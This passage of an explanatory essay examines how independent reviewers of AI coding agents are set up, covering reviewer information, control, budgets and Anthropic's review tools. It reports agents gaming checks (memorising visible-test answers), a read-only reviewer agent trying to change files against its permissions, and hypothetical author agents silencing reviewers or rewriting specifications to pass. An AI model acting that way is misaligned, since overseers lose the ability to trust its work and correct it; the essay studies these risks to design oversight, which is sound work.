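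In Sion and April's study, by contrast, seeing the code from the start seemed to make gaps harder to notice. The difference may be that a model working with a database has to make a choice, while a finished program already contains the author's choice. If so, a reviewer should try to write its own tests or rough design before opening the program, because reading the specification carefully may not be enough.

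Agents that don't notice a gap tend to act on a guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent setups on vague instructions for running computer systems. When an instruction left the target unclear, the agents often acted on the wrong target, and signs that a mistake could do wide damage only weakly affected their behaviour. Training can help with simpler requests. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. But the vagueness of those general requests was visible from the start, unlike most of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks.

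### Asking before the code exists

Asking about a requirement before building the software leaves less work to redo. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client who had the complete requirements, then built the software without further help. The table gives the share of jobs that passed every acceptance test for the two models tested under all three conditions.

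| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Letting the agents ask questions closed at least half of the gap. Of the nine models tested this way, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the agents were told to clarify important details and the simulated client was always available and knew every answer. In the real conversations behind the jobs, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange, when a freelancer might already have started work.

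An agent can also misunderstand the answers it receives. Depending on the model, agents wrongly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. A later reviewer could catch these mistakes, but only with access to the client's answers, and a specification-only reviewer doesn't see that conversation. Unless someone copies the answers into the specification, the agent's good questions improve the program without giving the reviewer any more information.

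Sometimes the owner doesn't know a requirement or is mistaken about it, but the project's code, records or behaviour reveal it. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 64 tasks that put a simulated user in this position. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks when it had all the requirements and 11% when it had only the user's instruction. Across eight leading models, the completion rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. In 72 of 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had mishandled evidence that the project could provide. In about a fifth, a test run had printed the violation and the agent had not fixed it. For requirements like these, the reviewer needs the project's logs and records more than a conversation with the owner.

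### Repairing the specification

The most lasting fix is to write the missing fact into the requirement. Qi and colleagues tried this by rewording requirements in plain language, without naming any code. In scenarios where developers compared a whole response, the researchers replaced a step about a single field with a statement that the whole response must match. The number of adequate tests from GPT-6 Luna rose from 2 to 14 out of 17. On 60 requirements with an ambiguous starting situation, it rose from 25 to 36.

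The person who reworded these requirements knew what was missing because they had seen the developers' tests. The gains show the value of a complete requirement, but an ordinary team would first have to discover the gap. An easier change, which didn't require knowing what was missing, was to tell agents to set up each situation with the project's own files and tools instead of building objects themselves. This raised adequacy by 6 to 15 points on 231 other requirements.

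A reviewer cannot repair an incomplete specification by taking the missing answer from the program under review, because the program shows only what its author chose. Konstantinou and colleagues found that, even when the descriptions were deliberately weakened, testers who saw only the description caught more faults than testers who also saw the faulty code. A reviewing model can draft the missing sentence, but the specification's owner has to approve it. Otherwise a wrong guess could become a written rule, and later reviewers would reject correct programs for breaking it.

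The payment service's specification would need only one more sentence, on empty retry keys. The two shops would write that sentence differently, and a reviewer could then approve the program for the first shop and reject it for the second.

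## Whether separate information is enough without separate management and budget

Suppose a reviewer in a fresh session tests Ana's payment service with a second login and finds the double charge. The agent that wrote the service also runs the project and started the reviewer, so it can close the reviewer's session or start another with different instructions. It can also edit the specification to say that retry keys belong to the login session. The program then satisfies its specification, and the next reviewer will approve it. The first reviewer had all the information it needed, but the agent controlled what happened to the finding.

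Sion and April adapt the other two separations in IEEE 1012 to agents. Managerial independence means that the author's control loop doesn't start, configure or stop the reviewer. Incentive independence, their counterpart to financial independence, means that the reviewer's objective isn't tied to the author's success. They argue for both, but their experiment varied only what the reviewer saw and which model did the reviewing.

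### Who controls the reviewer and the specification

A fixed rule outside the author's session can determine when a review starts, for example on every proposed change. Controlling the specification is harder, because the author is often the first to notice that it is wrong. In Sion and April's procedure, before coding begins, a person approves the claims to be demonstrated. The author can still propose a correction, but someone else has to accept it.

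Telling an agent not to touch something is a weak safeguard. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for restricting access in software, since an agent that cannot open a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested such a restriction by asking two read-only reviewers to change files. Claude Code had no tools for writing. Codex tried to make the changes in all five trials, and its permissions blocked them every time. Similarly, tests aren't really hidden if the author can open the folder that contains them.

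Separate sessions and job queues don't determine who controls the agents. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system that gives the author and tester agents separate sessions and job queues, and acknowledges that this is not formal independence. Whoever runs the system can still reconfigure either agent.

Most public descriptions of agents are vague about these arrangements. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers and documents and found a clearly independent checker in only four. They also note that a checker may inspect the result but have no authority to stop its release. One person did the classification, and some systems may have controls that their makers haven't described, so the count isn't an estimate of how many agents lack independent checks.

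### What the reviewer is rewarded for, and who pays

Someone still chooses a model's objective, even though the model has no contract to renew. Sion and April give the example of a reviewer that is rewarded when every check passes and so has the same incentive as the author. This incentive could come from training or from an instruction such as "help us release this today". A team could also create it accidentally by replacing any reviewer that objects too often. Rewarding each finding would instead encourage false rejections.

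A reviewer also needs tokens that the author can't use. Otherwise, an author that uses most of the budget on repairs leaves little for the review, even if nobody intended to weaken it. Xu and Chen's system won't start a reviewer that draws on the author's allowance. In one run, the author used up its allowance and the reviewer could still work, but a single run is little evidence of reliability.

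Their tests also showed that an interrupted review can turn into an approval. An earlier version of the system accepted a clean verdict when only 1% of the material had reached the reviewer. Other versions accepted reviews that had been cancelled at the last moment or had ended in an error. If a budget runs out halfway through a review, the record should read "not reviewed".

### Why the author shouldn't see the tests

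Withholding the author's conversation from the reviewer protects the reviewer's judgement. Hiding the reviewer's tests from the author also prevents the author from using them to write a program that passes those tests and little else.

Sion and April therefore let the reviewer send back only a counterexample: the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violates. For Ana's service, this would be the sequence of two logins and two requests with key 17, the two resulting charges, and the rule that keys belong to users. The author repairs the program without receiving the test code or a suggested fix, and the reviewer reruns the whole frozen test set. After three rounds, any remaining violation goes into the report.

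A counterexample still reveals one test case to the author. A careless author could add a special rule for key 17, and rerunning the same test wouldn't expose it. The other frozen tests might expose it, and repeating the scenario with a new key would. The limit on rounds also restricts how many test cases the author can collect.

Another of their rules forbids the reviewer from repairing the program. A reviewer who repairs it becomes a second author with an interest in seeing the work pass, and nobody independent has checked the repair. The rule slows the work when the fix is obvious. Sion and April's results don't show whether either rule helps, because every arrangement with a reviewer followed both rules and the author's programs were already correct.

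*SpecBench* provides better evidence that visible tests are a poor guide to quality, especially in large programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks whose reference programs were under 10,000 lines, but 100 points on tasks whose reference programs were above 25,000 lines. Size was only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated the gap.

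More time spent on the visible tests did not reliably help. An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, had three 2025 models speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a better public score but no real improvement was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. Having the model criticise its own progress whenever the score rose cut the overall rate of such false gains from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of ten tasks. The model was reviewing its own work during the same run, with its whole history in view, so the result is a reason for caution about self-review more than about reviewers in general.

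A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also come from behaviour that the development tests never covered. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that had been developed with a different public test suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, and its development suite contained only valid ones. So the reviewer's tests need to cover different behaviour as well as stay hidden. The stronger evidence for hiding them is the agent that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table, since it could have stored the hidden tests' answers too if it had seen them.

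### When the author answers back

After the reviewer reports the double charge, the author may reply that it can't happen because each customer has only one session. If the reviewer accepts this, the author has passed on in one message the misreading that the reviewer had avoided by starting in a fresh session.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle long review discussions. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 code changes from public projects, each with two to ten rounds of human comments and revisions. A model reads the latest code and the discussion so far, then lists the defects and labels each as new, open, resolved or reopened. Models drafted the reference answers and developers checked them.

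The best of seven models had an F1 of 55%, and most of the models did worse in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 65% in the second round to 48% in the seventh, while GPT-5.2 was steadier. Four programmers then classified the models' errors. The table gives the causes of missed defects.

| Why the model missed a defect | Share |
|---|---|
| It lost track of a defect that was still open | 25.1% |
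| It overlooked effects in other files | 23.4% |
| It didn't understand what the code was supposed to mean or do | 22.3% |
| It took a partial fix for a complete one | 15.2% |
| It trusted the developer's statement without checking the code | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.5% |

The largest group of false alarms (32.5%) involved defects that the developer had already fixed, so losing track of the discussion was a much bigger problem than believing the developer.

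But 6.5% may understate the danger of persuasion. Zheng and colleagues say that some models also accepted partial fixes because of the developer's response, so persuasion may account for part of the 15.2% too. They also removed changes that were later found to have introduced bugs, which would exclude many cases where a developer had persuaded the human reviewers to accept a real fault. The models only read these discussions, so no developer replied to their objections, and the study didn't compare them with models that saw the code alone. The models are also about a year old.

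Frozen tests offer some protection here, because the second-login test gives the same result however good the author's argument is. Authors still need a way to object, since some findings are wrong. Sion and April let the author reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. If the specification doesn't settle the matter, the specification's owner should decide. A fresh session for each round would keep old arguments away from the reviewer, but the reviewer would still need a list of open findings.

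### What a separate reviewer costs

The case against an outside reviewer is that it is slow, expensive and easy to ignore, as the Shuttle programme ignored most of its contractor's recommendations. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this case. It tested three arrangements of agents, with 30 minutes for each of 20 bug-fixing tasks. The first used an ordinary coding agent, and the second added a reviewer that could return the work once. In the third, only a separate control program could record work as accepted, after checking that each report and review referred to the right version.

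The ordinary agent's work passed hidden tests on 14 of 20 tasks. The figure was 11 of 19 with a reviewer and 7 of 19 with the control program. None of the 19 runs with the control program completed the approval process, so the seven correct repairs remained unapproved. Eight of these runs stalled because the report or the record of the change wasn't in the required form, and six failed during setup.

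This result counts against that control program, but it is weaker evidence against separate command. Most of the failures were clerical, and the paper recommends giving such paperwork to ordinary software. The reviewer also shared the author's 30 minutes, so the review had no protected budget. The team had planned 140 runs but cut the study short after seeing interim results. On the 18 tasks with results for both reviewed arrangements, the controlled one did worse on four and better on none, which could be chance (p = 0.125).

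No experiment described here separates the effect of management or budget from the effect of information. Sion and April's test software started every reviewer. *LoopSkill* changed the chain of command at the same time as the record-keeping and the time left for coding, and Xu and Chen had no comparison group with a shared budget. A direct test would keep the reviewer, its information and its token limit the same, and let the author decide in half the runs whether to call the reviewer and when to stop it. The author would have to make enough mistakes to produce a measurable number of faulty releases.

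*Code Review*, the documentation for a service from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists an average of $15–25 and 20 minutes per review. At $20 each, a team with 100 changes a month would pay $2,000 to review each change once, or $8,000 to review four versions of each. Many of those reviews may find nothing important. In Xu and Chen's small pilot, a model rated 8 of 20 reviews as containing a finding that mattered. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its own code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though substantive comments aren't necessarily correct.

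### Where released tools put the reviewer

Anthropic's hosted Code Review has some managerial independence. An owner of the customer's account turns it on and decides whether it runs once per change, after every update or only on request. The service posts comments but doesn't block a release, though a team can write its own rule that does. It doesn't respond to replies, so the author can't get a finding withdrawn by arguing against it there.

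The author may still influence the reviewer's instructions. A file called `REVIEW.md` in the project overrides the service's default guidance. An agent that can edit this file can affect reviews of its own later work, unless a person must approve the edit. Anthropic suggests using the file to skip things like generated code and "machine-authored branches". The latter phrase probably refers to routine automated updates, but it could also describe a coding agent's work.

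The review budget is only partly protected. Anthropic bills these reviews separately from the customer's normal allowance, so ordinary coding doesn't use up the review money. But when the organisation reaches its monthly limit, the service skips the review and reports this in a comment. Developers can rate each finding, and Anthropic uses the ratings to tune the reviewer. This should reduce false alarms, but it also gives the people under review some influence over how strict the reviewer becomes.

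The `/code-review` command is closer to the author because a developer runs it from the session where the work is happening. The reviewer has its own context, but its findings return to that session, and the `--fix` option applies them to the code. This is convenient for catching mistakes early, but `--fix` breaks the rule against reviewers making repairs.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a third arrangement, in which the platform starts a grader in a separate context. The user writes the criteria, the grader reports which ones the work fails, and the agent tries again. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that the grader "pinpoints what needs to change", which is more help than Sion and April would allow. The agent also works towards the criteria directly, so they can become a target, as visible tests can. By default the agent gets three rounds, and the user can allow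 up to 20. Once the agent reaches the limit, the platform does not grade the work again.
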